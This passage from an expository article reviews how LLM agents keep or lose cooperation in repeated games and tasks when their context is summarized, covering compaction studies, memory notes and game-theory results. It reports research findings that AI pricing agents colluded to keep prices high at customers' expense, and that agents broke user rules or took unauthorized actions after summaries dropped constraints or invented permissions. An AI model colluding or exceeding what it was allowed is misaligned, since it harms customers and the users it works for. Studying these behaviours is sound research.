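Everything that has to be carried over, except the promises, fits into 30 bits or a line of text. For example, the line could be "Round 400. You defected first in round 396, and the partner retaliated in 397. Defections so far: you 3, partner 2." A summary such as "the partner has cooperated in most rounds" omits who defected first, so an agent relying on it may take the partner's next defection for an attack, although the agent itself started the quarrel.

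Promises are harder to condense. Two agents might agree in round 310 to take turns exploiting each other until round 450, unless one of them misses a turn. After a reset, an agent whose summary omits the agreement sees a partner that defects every other round. But a summary that includes the end round can restore the temptation to defect in a known last round.

A more general standard comes from Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, a method for training agents that compact their context. They hold that a summary should preserve the behavior that the full history would have produced. To measure the difference, they let the model continue from the summary and compare the probability of each word with the probability that the same model gives it when it has the original text. For a single choice between cooperating and defecting, let p be the probability of cooperation given the full record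 and q the probability given the summary. The measure is then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a recent betrayal makes the agent cooperate with probability 0.2, a summary that omits the betrayal and results in a cooperation probability of 0.9 scores 1.15. A summary that results in a probability of 0.25 scores 0.007.

Jiang and colleagues use this measure to train models both to write summaries and to act on them. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.6 percentage points higher on a web-research test, and 4.3 points higher on a software test, than one rewarded only for finishing its tasks.

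Judging a summary by whether it preserves an agent's behavior suits an agent that already responds sensibly to the full record. In Liu and colleagues' repeated-game experiments, many agents that saw 80 rounds stopped cooperating and rarely recovered. A summary that preserved their behavior would preserve the loss of cooperation too.

### How much text the facts need

Tirmazi and colleagues give a way to calculate how long a summary must be. In their model, a program condenses a set of facts into a message of limited length before any question arrives. The agent then has to answer the question from the message alone.

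Computer scientists study this problem as one-way communication. Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob cannot reply. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with at most a given error rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length. The proof is short because the model that writes the summary does Alice's job and the model that reads it does Bob's. Decades of results about such messages therefore apply to summaries. For example, if Alice needs at least 1,000 bits, no model can write an adequate summary in fewer, however capable it is.

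The length a summary needs depends on which questions the agent may have to answer later. Suppose it must be able to say whether its partner defected in any given round of the past 500. If the partner defected five times, there are about 255 billion ways to place those defections, so an exact record takes 38 bits. If it defected in half the rounds, the record takes almost 500. Recording only whether the partner has ever defected takes one bit in either case. An agent with a fixed strategy needs only enough bits to identify its current state, as in automata theory, while an agent that reasons afresh each round may need to answer many more questions.

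A program that can only keep selected pieces of the record may need more memory than one that can write anything. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case with n possible items in which writing needs n bits and selecting needs n log₂ n bits. In a repeated game, a summary can state in a few tokens that the partner has defected 37 times, while a program that can only keep original lines of about 20 tokens each needs about 740 tokens to preserve the same fact.

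The theorem covers only a single compaction, which is the most favorable case because a summary of a summary can only lose more. It also assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary, but a partner in a game learns something about the summary from each of the agent's moves. If an agent doesn't react to a small betrayal committed just before a reset, the partner can infer that such betrayals are left out of the summary and commit more of them. Tirmazi and colleagues leave this case open.

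They also tested Anthropic's commercial compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the model's context, about 500,000 tokens, and stated in the compaction instruction that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses on the list. The model was wrong on 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong on 2%.

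The baseline was a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that tests whether an item is probably in a set. A filter of the same size as the summaries would err on about a third of the questions. The summaries described the list in general terms (many fake payment pages, many Canadian topics) and proposed ways to guess. The guesses differed between runs, so the model missed 97% of the addresses on the list with one summary and 63% with another.

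This experiment was much harder than carrying a game across a reset. Each summary had about 14,000 bits for 15,000 addresses, less than one bit each, and at that size even the best possible method gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. Recording both players' moves over 500 rounds takes only 1,000 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues also stress that they tested one service with one model and one kind of data. The result matters for reciprocity because the model was told exactly what the summary was for and still wrote a description of the list's general character. A similar summary of a game would describe a mostly friendly partner and leave out which of its defections were retaliation.

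### What real summaries leave out

Coding agents provide the best evidence of which instructions are lost in summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent in which the agent compacted its context at least once. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then used a separate model call to judge whether the next summary still contained each one.

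The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the rules about what to leave alone. A second judge, from a different company, found more losses overall (24.5%) but the same gap between the requirements about what to build and the other two kinds. Salle and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and colleagues, mostly of smaller open models, in which users' constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time. How much a summary keeps therefore varies greatly with the model and the set-up.

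Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

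Compaction hurt the agents' task scores much less. Salle and colleagues triggered it at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the choice of threshold barely changed the scores of the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly. The researchers explain that a coding agent's progress is saved in files it can reread, while a rule about how to work often exists only in the conversation. A partner's past conduct is also recorded only in the conversation, unless the program logs the moves.

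It is less clear that the missing rules changed what the agents did. In runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real sessions, agents broke 29% of those omitted and 19% of those kept. Both differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so omissions from a summary cannot have caused them.

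### What real summaries add

A summary can also contain things that never happened or nobody asked for. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced such additions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose summaries have fixed headings. The agent did 90 everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, three times each, and compacted its context as it worked.

Min and Chen checked whether 26,881 summary entries had a source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. The share without one was 3.4% for entries listing exact identifiers, 21% for decisions, 67.7% for open tasks and 86.1% for pending requests from the user. These shares are upper limits, because the model that did the checking tended to miss sources. In a smaller check, entries with and without a source were correct about equally often.

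In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. Fifteen of these entries changed the meaning of the user's request. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it found, including those the friend had not asked for. Five other entries were instructions to report a result that nobody wanted. The evidence is limited because the 35 failures came from only ten scenarios, one of which accounted for nine, and because language models traced the failures to the summary entries.

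A summary of a game could go wrong in the same way by turning "I'll forgive one more mistake" into "the partner forgives mistakes". Instructions for writing summaries rarely guard against this. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of them from widely used agent programs and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. OpenClaw's are unusual in telling the model to attribute each statement and disagreement to the right person, which is the closest any of them come to requiring a record of who defected first. But they also tell the model to remove stale detail, so it might drop a betrayal that was followed by 200 peaceful rounds.

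Min and Chen's remedy is to delete every summary entry that has no source in the outputs or the previous summary. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. In a game, the same filter could also delete an agent's own plan, such as "defect until round 60, then forgive", because the plan has no source in the moves. An agent that loses this plan may stop punishing early or never stop.

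Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied small open models on office and coding tasks in which a ledger listed the actions that needed approval. At compaction, the model wrote a summary for a fresh run of itself that saw only the summary and the standing instructions. On new versions of the tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an invented restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented permission. The true rates are probably higher, because the AI models that checked the summaries read only those that a simple program had flagged.

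Chu traced some of these errors to real events. One agent asked to publish a document to the wrong place, was refused, and wrote that publishing in general needed approval. In other cases someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it, but the summary still listed it as valid. Very similar errors can occur in a repeated game, where a summary can turn a single defection into a claim that the partner always defects, or list a truce as still in force after a message has ended it.

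To test whether the false sentences changed behavior, Chu reran the successor from the same point with each one replaced by neutral filler. The test planned in advance found no clear effect for invented restrictions. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new versions found a weak effect (p = 0.027). Removing false permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but Chu chose that analysis after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

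Changing one sentence in the standing instructions worked much better. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, and invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Agents were about as likely as before to ask for the approvals that the ledger did require. In a game, the equivalent would be to define an unprovoked defection in the fixed instructions instead of warning the agent that some partners can't be trusted.

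### From office work to reciprocity

In these studies, each agent worked for a user on a task rather than playing a game with other agents, and nobody gained by exploiting what its summary left out. Applying the results to reciprocity means assuming that a model summarizes a partner's conduct much as it summarizes a user's rules, and that an agent acts on what its summary contains. The studies don't test the first assumption, and their evidence on the second is mixed.

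If the rates did carry over, they would affect the parts of a reciprocal strategy very differently. In the ten-round blocks, with δ = 0.998 and one summary that both agents share, an offender loses almost ten times as much from a full block of punishment as it gains from the offence. Punishment therefore deters defection even if the summary records only about one offence in ten. It would still easily do so if the summary lost 36% of offences, the loss rate for users' rules about how to work and what to leave alone.

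Losing the rule is more serious. Salle and colleagues' agents had lost about a third of their task rules after one compaction and almost two thirds after ten. An agent that no longer has the rule "answer an unprovoked defection with one block of defection" may not retaliate, even if it has a correct record of the offence. This is another reason to put the rule in the fixed instructions, so that only the record of play has to be summarised.

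The harm from an invented offence depends on how long agents punish it. Chu found that gpt-oss-20b invented restrictions at a rate of 2.4% on new versions of the tasks. If the same share of resets added a false offence, agents that punish for one block would waste about 2% of their rounds. Agents that punish forever would stop cooperating after about 42 resets on average, or some 420 rounds, even though no agent had defected first.

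## Experiments with summaries and self-written notes

The studies of office and coding agents involved no opponent. Other researchers have changed the record of past rounds in games between agents by presenting the same rounds in different forms, cutting the record partway through, or letting agents keep notes alongside it.

### The same rounds in a different form

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. The first network has two routes, each with one stretch that always deducts 210 points and one that deducts 10 points per driver on it. In equilibrium nine drivers take each route, and everyone loses 300 points. The second network adds a shortcut, with no deduction, that lets a driver use both traffic-dependent stretches and avoid both fixed ones. A traffic-dependent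 stretch deducts at most 180 points, less than the 210 on a fixed one, so each driver always does better by taking the shortcut. But when all 18 drivers take it, each loses 360 points.

Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox, and it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the shortcut is defection and staying off it is cooperation. If nine drivers are on each old route and one of them switches to the shortcut, that driver's travel cost falls from 300 to 190, while the cost for each of the nine drivers on the other route rises by 10. The drivers knew that the game would last 40 rounds, so by backward induction the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the shortcut every time. Moving closer to equilibrium therefore benefits everyone in the first network but amounts to mutual defection in the second.

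Goodyear and colleagues created eight formats for the record by combining three choices. The record was either the whole conversation so far, including the agent's own earlier replies, or a list of results by round. It showed either payoffs or regret, which is how much more the driver could have earned that round by taking the best route. It covered either everyone's routes or only the driver's own. The table gives the average number of drivers who took the shortcut.

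| What the record showed | Whole conversation | List of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Goodyear and colleagues call the list a summary, but it keeps the full record of play from every round and leaves out the agent's earlier reasoning. The list brought drivers closer to equilibrium in every row and made them switch routes less often. When people played the same game in an earlier laboratory study, an average of 14.8 drivers took the shortcut.

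In the first network, about 40% of drivers given the list took the less crowded route, compared with about 15% of those given the whole conversation. After reading some of the replies, the researchers suggest that agents given the whole conversation often reacted only to the latest round. The list raised payoffs in the first network but mostly lowered them in the second. A format that helps agents find their best reply can lower their payoffs when everyone's best reply is to defect.

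The regret formats would be especially risky in a prisoner's dilemma, because regret is calculated with the partner's move held fixed. With the payoffs used so far, a player's regret is 2 after mutual cooperation, 1 after being exploited, and 0 after any defection. A regret summary therefore makes every cooperative move look like a mistake, including the moves that kept cooperation going.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reciprocity between two players, because a driver could punish someone for taking the shortcut only by crowding a road that others also used.

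In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each condition. They presented the history of play either in tabular form or as sentences, with or without statistics such as cooperation rates, total payoffs and counts of each joint outcome. They also varied how the prompt described the game and how it laid out the persona, a short description of the character the agent should play. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

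| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

In the first row, only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. Gemini's difference was larger but could be due to chance, because its runs varied more. By contrast, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% to 23.0% when the researchers turned the persona from two sentences into a bulleted list with nearly the same content. Experimenters comparing two kinds of summary therefore have to keep the rest of the prompt identical, including its layout.

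Adding the statistics had no consistent effect. For GPT-5.2, it lowered cooperation by 1.3 points with the table and raised it by 1.8 points with the sentences. A model can count ten rounds by itself, so totals might matter more after several hundred. All four versions kept every round, so the experiment tested rewording, not compression.

Small effects of format can grow when both players respond to each other. For Gemini, replacing the plain table with sentences and statistics changed cooperation by an average of 1.8 points against four fixed opponents, but by 13.8 points against another copy of itself. For Claude Haiku, the change was larger against the fixed opponents (8.9 points) than against a copy (2.5 points).

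Ye and colleagues varied the amount of history in a second simulation, in which 100 agents posted on a social network for 15 rounds. When agents remembered four rounds instead of two, those using three of the four models interacted more with others who shared their opinion. The agents could not cooperate or defect in this simulation, so the result does not apply to reciprocity.

### Cutting the record partway through

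In the 2026 workshop paper *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues imitated a reset with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each agent played 20 rounds against a program that always defects. After 14 rounds, the researchers removed the program's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

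| Record after round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points | Difference from untouched record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 | |
| Partner's defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 | +0.3 |
| Last three rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 | +1.0 |
| Last seven rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 | −1.7 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of a partner's defections deepens the collapse of cooperation. This conflicts with their own control group, where the record was left intact and cooperation still fell by 5.4 points. Once that fall is subtracted (last column), the remaining differences are under two points, some positive and some negative. Each "after" figure rests on 288 choices, so chance could produce differences of that size. If deletion caused the fall, cutting the record to three rounds should have reduced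 cooperation more than cutting it to seven, but it reduced it less.

Half of the runs provide a further check because their agents never received any game history, so there was nothing to delete. Cooperation still fell by 6.0 points in the group that was meant to have defections deleted from its record, compared with 0.7 points in the control group. In the other half, where agents did see the history, the group whose history was left unchanged had the largest fall of any group, 10.0 points.

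Most of that 10-point fall comes from the first round, in which all agents with a history cooperated. After they saw one defection, cooperation in the control group dropped to 4%. The first round is one of 14 in the "before" average and raises it by six or seven points, while the "after" average contains no such round.

The choice of partner also makes the results hard to interpret. Cooperating less is better play against this partner, as it was in Fontana and colleagues' test against a constant defector. An agent that keeps defecting after the cut may be following a habit, or it may have judged its partner correctly.

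When agents had neither a history nor written reflections, exactly 50% of their moves were cooperative both before and after the cut. This would happen if two models always cooperated and two always defected. An agent that loses its history and notes in a reset may fall back on a similar habit, which would depend on the model.

#### What the reflections suggest

In half of the runs, Monoli and colleagues asked agents to write reflections on their play, which the program included in later prompts. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 points among those that did not. All four models showed a gap in this direction, but the gap was also 5.0 points in the control group, so much of it was not caused by deletion. Writing down that the partner keeps defecting may make agents quicker to stop cooperating.

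The deletion left the reflections in place because the program treated them as the agent's own output, not part of the game record. An agent could therefore lose all record of the partner's defections and still read its earlier conclusion that it had to defect. The gap between agents with and without reflections was largest, at 8.5 points, in the group whose record no longer showed the partner's defections. This is consistent with the reflections keeping retaliation going, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The paper's text and table also differ on whether the largest fall with reflections occurred with three rounds left or seven.

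An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some indirect support. They replaced the real history with an invented peaceful record, and cooperation rose. Their prompts contained no earlier reasoning, whereas Monoli and colleagues' agents kept their own text, and cooperation did not return. The two experiments used different models and partners, so the comparison only suggests an explanation.

A direct test would delete the reflections in some runs and keep them in others, as Monoli and colleagues propose for future work. It would also need a partner that starts cooperating after the cut, so that an agent that keeps defecting does worse as a result.

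### Retaliation that outlives the record

Notes can make a punishment last longer than a history window allows. In the earlier example, mutual defection gives 2.8 points and ten rounds of punishment are slightly too few to deter. If two agents with ten-round windows both wrote "defect until round 23" after an offence in round 12, the punishment would last eleven rounds. With δ = 0.998, the offender would then lose 2.17 points, more than the 2 it gained.

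The same persistence makes mistakes harder to correct, because the rounds that could show a note is wrong eventually leave the window. If an agent wrongly notes that a tit-for-tat partner always defects, mutual defection soon fills the window, as it could in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' test, and the visible record seems to confirm the note.

How long a fact stays in an agent's note depends on how the agent updates the note. If the agent rewrites the whole note every round and has a 1% chance of dropping a given fact each time, the fact has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. If the chance of dropping it is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance of surviving. Storing facts as separate entries that stay until the agent edits them avoids this loss, but outdated entries stay too.

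### Notes in a game without conflict

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, compared both kinds of notes in a signalling game between two copies of GPT-5.4-mini. The sender sees four objects, learns which is the target, and sends a short string of letters with no agreed meaning. The receiver sees the same objects and the string, and picks an object. Both then learn the right answer. They have 200 rounds to develop a shared code for eight objects, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

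In the first study, all agents saw the last 20 rounds and had 27 possible codes. The table shows accuracy in the last 50 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| What agents had besides the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A shared table of successful codes, kept by the program | 83% |
| Nothing | 66% |
| A private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| Ten private entries, edited one at a time | 53% |
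| The ten entries and a general note | 46% |

Private notes did not help by the end of these games. Agents that kept notes as separate entries let outdated and conflicting ones pile up. Their general notes stopped changing by about round 30 and mostly repeated the instructions in the prompt. Agents with a notebook did better for a while, reaching 77% in rounds 101 to 150, but then fell back. The sender's notebooks suggest this happened because the sender started using old codes for different objects, so what the receiver had learned no longer applied. Talebirad and colleagues call this convention drift.

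Notes helped when there were 64 possible codes. In one test, agents without notes got 50% right with a window of five rounds, 34% with ten, and 52% with either 20 or 40. Agents with a notebook got 94% right with a ten-round window.

A ten-round window contains no example for about two of the eight objects on average, so notes can supply the missing information. But agents did no better with a 40-round window, which has examples for nearly all the objects, than with a 20-round one. Talebirad and colleagues infer that agents without notes have trouble turning many examples into a settled code, even when the examples are in the window.

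Each of these figures comes from a single run. When the researchers ran the 64-code game three times with 20 rounds in view, agents averaged 76% with notebooks and 58% with the window alone. So the advantage of notes is probably smaller than it looks from the 94% figure, and with three runs it could still be due to chance.

Both agents in this game have the same goal, so neither gains by misleading the other or exploiting gaps in the other's notes. The result is relevant to reciprocity mainly because players who reciprocate also need conventions, such as how long a punishment lasts. Writing a convention down can keep it fixed, but an agent that rewrites its notes every round can also change the convention without its partner knowing.

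### Notes between competitors

In an earlier experiment, agents with opposing interests wrote notes for themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Sellers that both keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and undercutting is a form of defection. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The agents could not exchange messages, and the prompt did not suggest that they collude.

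Prices were above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. With the version that stressed long-run profit, total profits came close to what a single monopolist would earn. In those runs, a price cut of 1 by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 0.10 in the next period and 0.05 in the one after, and by the fifth period the response was below 0.01. Such short punishments fit easily into a 100-period record, so the agents did not need notes to carry them out.

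To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in finished games, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence, and erased its insights. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus the cost), while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Erasing the insights may have had its own effect, but the opposite results for the two kinds of sentence indicate that the content of the plans mattered.

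The replacements took place only in periods 2 to 13, when the record still covered the whole game. They show that notes can influence an agent that still has all the facts, but not that notes preserve a strategy after the facts behind it are no longer in the record. Every agent in the main experiment also kept notes, so it is unclear how high prices would have been without them.

The 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper reports that the main findings still hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It also cites a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Fish and colleagues write that since they designed the experiment, memory modules that do the same job as its plans and insights have become standard in language agents.

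### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows how repeated compaction affects reciprocity.

| Study | Rounds | What agents had of the past | Conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues | 40 | Every round | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 10 | Every round | Yes |
| Monoli and colleagues | 20 | Every round until a single cut, in half of the runs | Yes, but the partner never adapts |
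| Talebirad and colleagues | 200 | Last 5 to 40 rounds, with or without notes | No |
| Fish and colleagues | 300 | Last 100 rounds and notes | Yes |

Fish and colleagues' pricing game comes closest to an experiment in which the record is reset and a summary has to replace it. The game runs for more periods than the agents can see at once, and they rewrite their notes every period. But old periods drop out of view one at a time, so there is no reset.

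The missing experiment is a long game with conflicting interests in which a model repeatedly summarizes the agents' messages and reasoning as they outgrow a set limit. At 1,500 tokens a round, a 600-round game would pass a 150,000-token limit several times but still fit into a million-token window, so a control group could play it with the full record. One agent could defect once shortly before the model writes a summary, and the experimenters could then check whether the summary mentions the defection and whether the partner responds to it.

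Several resets are necessary because a single cut cannot reveal losses that build up, as they did for Salle and colleagues' coding agents.

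## When each agent keeps a different account of the past

The one-bit rule for carrying a punishment across a reset assumes that both agents receive the same bit. But agent programs usually compact each agent's context separately. After playing the same 100 rounds, two agents continue under private monitoring, each with its own summary that the other can't read.

Forgetting does less damage when both agents forget the same thing. If both summaries omit B's defection in round 12, both agents carry on as though it never happened and still agree about what comes next. If only A's summary mentions it, B mistakes A's punishment for an attack and retaliates, and A counts the retaliation as a second offence. Each agent is acting sensibly on the record it has. If A were more careful, it might hesitate to punish at all, because it can't be sure that B knows the reason. But if B expects A to hesitate,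 it has less to fear from defecting.

### Tit-for-tat with a faulty memory

Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat, and in every round each independently misremembers the other's last move with a small probability ε. Keeping the latest round word for word would prevent this mistake, but the example shows what happens when agents disagree about who defected.

Consider any strategy that cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected. If a player cooperates in this round with probability x, a partner with the same strategy cooperates in the next round with probability px + q(1 − x). Unless the players copy each other perfectly, this probability settles at a value that no longer changes from round to round, so

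x = px + q(1 − x), which gives x = q/(1 − p + q).

For tit-for-tat with faulty memory, p = 1 − ε and q = ε. The formula gives ε/2ε, or 50%, however small ε is.

The error rate only determines how quickly cooperation falls to its long-run level. At ε = 0.001, two agents make their first error after about 500 rounds on average. The agent that made it defects, and the two then take turns exploiting each other until one of them errs again. That second error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. A 500-round game ends before cooperation falls that far, and its average cooperation rate is about 82%.

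Li and colleagues' running tally of defections sustains cooperation longer. In their model, errors were wrong moves that both players saw, so the players' tallies were always opposite and at most one could exceed the tolerance at a time. If A instead records a defection that B never committed, A's tally rises and B's stays the same. With a tolerance of 2, cooperation recovers after each of the first four such errors. After the fifth, the agents take turns exploiting each other, and after a sixth, both defect. At ε = 0.001, the fifth error comes after about 2,500 rounds, and from then on the long-run cooperation rate is again 50%.

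### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, always cooperates after its partner cooperates and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. Let g be the probability that a player forgives a defection it remembers. A player with faulty memory cooperates with probability p = 1 − ε(1 − g) after real cooperation and q = g + ε(1 − g) after real defection. The table gives the long-run cooperation rate from the formula above.

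| Chance of forgiving | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 92.4% | 67.9% |
| 1/3 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 85.7% |

Forgiving one defection in ten already helps a great deal if errors are rare. More forgiveness helps further, but it makes the agent easier to exploit. As with tit-for-tat, a partner who defects once gains 2 and can lose 3 in the next round, but now the loss comes only with probability 1 − g. In a very long game, defecting doesn't pay as long as

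3(1 − g) ≥ 2, that is, g ≤ 1/3.

A partner who always defects would earn 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g a round, which exceeds 3 only if g is above one half. A single defection becomes worthwhile at a lower g, so it sets the limit. In shorter games the limit is 1 − 2/(3δ), or about 0.26 at δ = 0.9.

Even at the limit, forgiveness lowers the generous player's payoff against a partner who never cooperates. The generous player earns 0.67 a round, where tit-for-tat would earn 1, and the partner earns 2.33 instead of 1.

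The 99.8% also assumes that both agents follow the rule. Below the limit, cooperating always earns a player more than retaliating, so an agent that works out its own interest would stop punishing. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. A developer can instruct two agents to be generous, but two selfish agents might not become generous on their own.

### Whether to act on one's own record

The two-round rule from earlier defects if either of the last two rounds had exactly one defector. It recovers from a false memory without deliberate forgiveness. The table shows what happens if both agents cooperated in round 12 but A's record wrongly shows that B defected. Each pair lists A's move first.

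| Round | Tit-for-tat | Permanent retaliation | Two-round rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | DC | DC | DC |
| 14 | CD | DD | DD |
| 15 | DC | DD | DD |
| 16 | CD | DD | CC |
| 17 | DC | DD | CC |

Under the two-round rule, A's punishment in round 13 is a mismatch that both agents see, and from then on their records lead to the same moves. If each agent misrecords one round in a thousand, they still cooperate about 99.5% of the time.

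An agent that reasons about its position would ask in round 13 whether the offence in its record is real. If B's record also contains the offence, following the rule earns A 1, 1 and 3 points in rounds 13 to 15, while cooperating in round 13 restarts the punishment and earns 0, 1 and 1. If B's record does not contain the offence, following the rule earns 5, 1 and 1, and cooperating earns 3, 3 and 3. Following the rule therefore gains A 3 points if B's record contains the offence and loses 2 if it does not. In a long game, it is the better choice if A thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B's record contains the offence.

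The chance that a recorded defection is real depends on how often B really defects. If B defects by accident in 1% of rounds and A misrecords B's move in 0.1%, a recorded defection is real about 91% of the time. If the two rates are swapped, it is real 9% of the time, and A should ignore it. The more reliably the agents cooperate, the less they should believe a recorded defection. If B never defected, every defection in A's record would be A's own mistake, so A would never punish, and B could start defecting safely.

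Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*. They consider private records that are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the moves, one player's record reveals nothing further about the other's. If both players' strategies prescribe a definite move after every record, neither can tell whether the other is due to punish or to reward, so neither can have a strict reason to do one or the other. They look for equilibria that hold for all sufficiently high discount factors δ, and in the prisoner's dilemma only constant defection qualifies.

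### When a short memory survives private records

Cooperation is easier to sustain when the agents' errors coincide. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) shows that permanent retaliation often stops being an equilibrium when players' records differ even slightly from a common public record, but strategies based on a fixed number of recent results can remain equilibria. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) extends both findings to records with more possible entries than the public result has.

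The positive theorem starts from a game in which everyone sees the same noisy result, and every result is possible whatever the players do. It requires an equilibrium with bounded recall in which each player strictly prefers the prescribed move after every sequence of results. The equilibrium survives if the players' records are close enough to public, meaning that whatever result a player records, that player is nearly certain the others recorded the same one. Because behavior depends on only a fixed number of recent results, the player can be nearly certain that the others' records match on all of them.

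Permanent retaliation has no such protection. Suppose two agents share a task that passes a test with probability 90% if both do their part, 50% if one does and 30% if neither does. With the usual payoffs and a common record, the threat to stop working for good after the first failure deters shirking if the discount factor δ is at least 0.77. Now suppose each agent keeps its own record, which is almost always correct. A's record shows a failure in round 12, so A stops working, but A believes there is a 1% chance that B recorded a pass and is still working.

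If the task keeps passing, A has to revise that estimate. A pass is more likely if B is still working (50%) than if B has stopped too (30%), so each pass multiplies the odds that B is still working by 5/3. The chance that B is still working is about 63% after ten passes in a row and above 99% after twenty. A would then do better by working again, so permanent retaliation is no longer the best reply to itself. Such a run of passes is rare, but Mailath and Morris note that changing the strategy only after these histories seems to require further changes elsewhere.

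This simple version of the argument would fail if a pass were more likely when neither agent works than when one does. But the argument works again when records are richer. For example, A's record might distinguish clean passes from passes with warnings, and a long run of one kind could suggest that B is still working. The general theorem concerns strategies with finitely many states in which some sequence of results can keep two players in different states forever, making different moves again and again. If at least one player's private record is rich enough, no strict equilibrium in such strategies survives, even when the records almost always agree.

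Mailath and Morris test given strategies, and their result doesn't rule out cooperation by other means, particularly with strategies that choose moves at random.

Mailath and Olszewski (2008) prove in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* that players who see each other's moves almost perfectly can reach nearly any payoffs in the folk theorem's range with strategies that survive small differences between their records. Their proof replaces a flawed one in the 2002 paper. It too requires the errors to be highly correlated, and Mailath and Olszewski note that the result cannot hold if the errors are conditionally independent.

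### When finite memory leaves only defection

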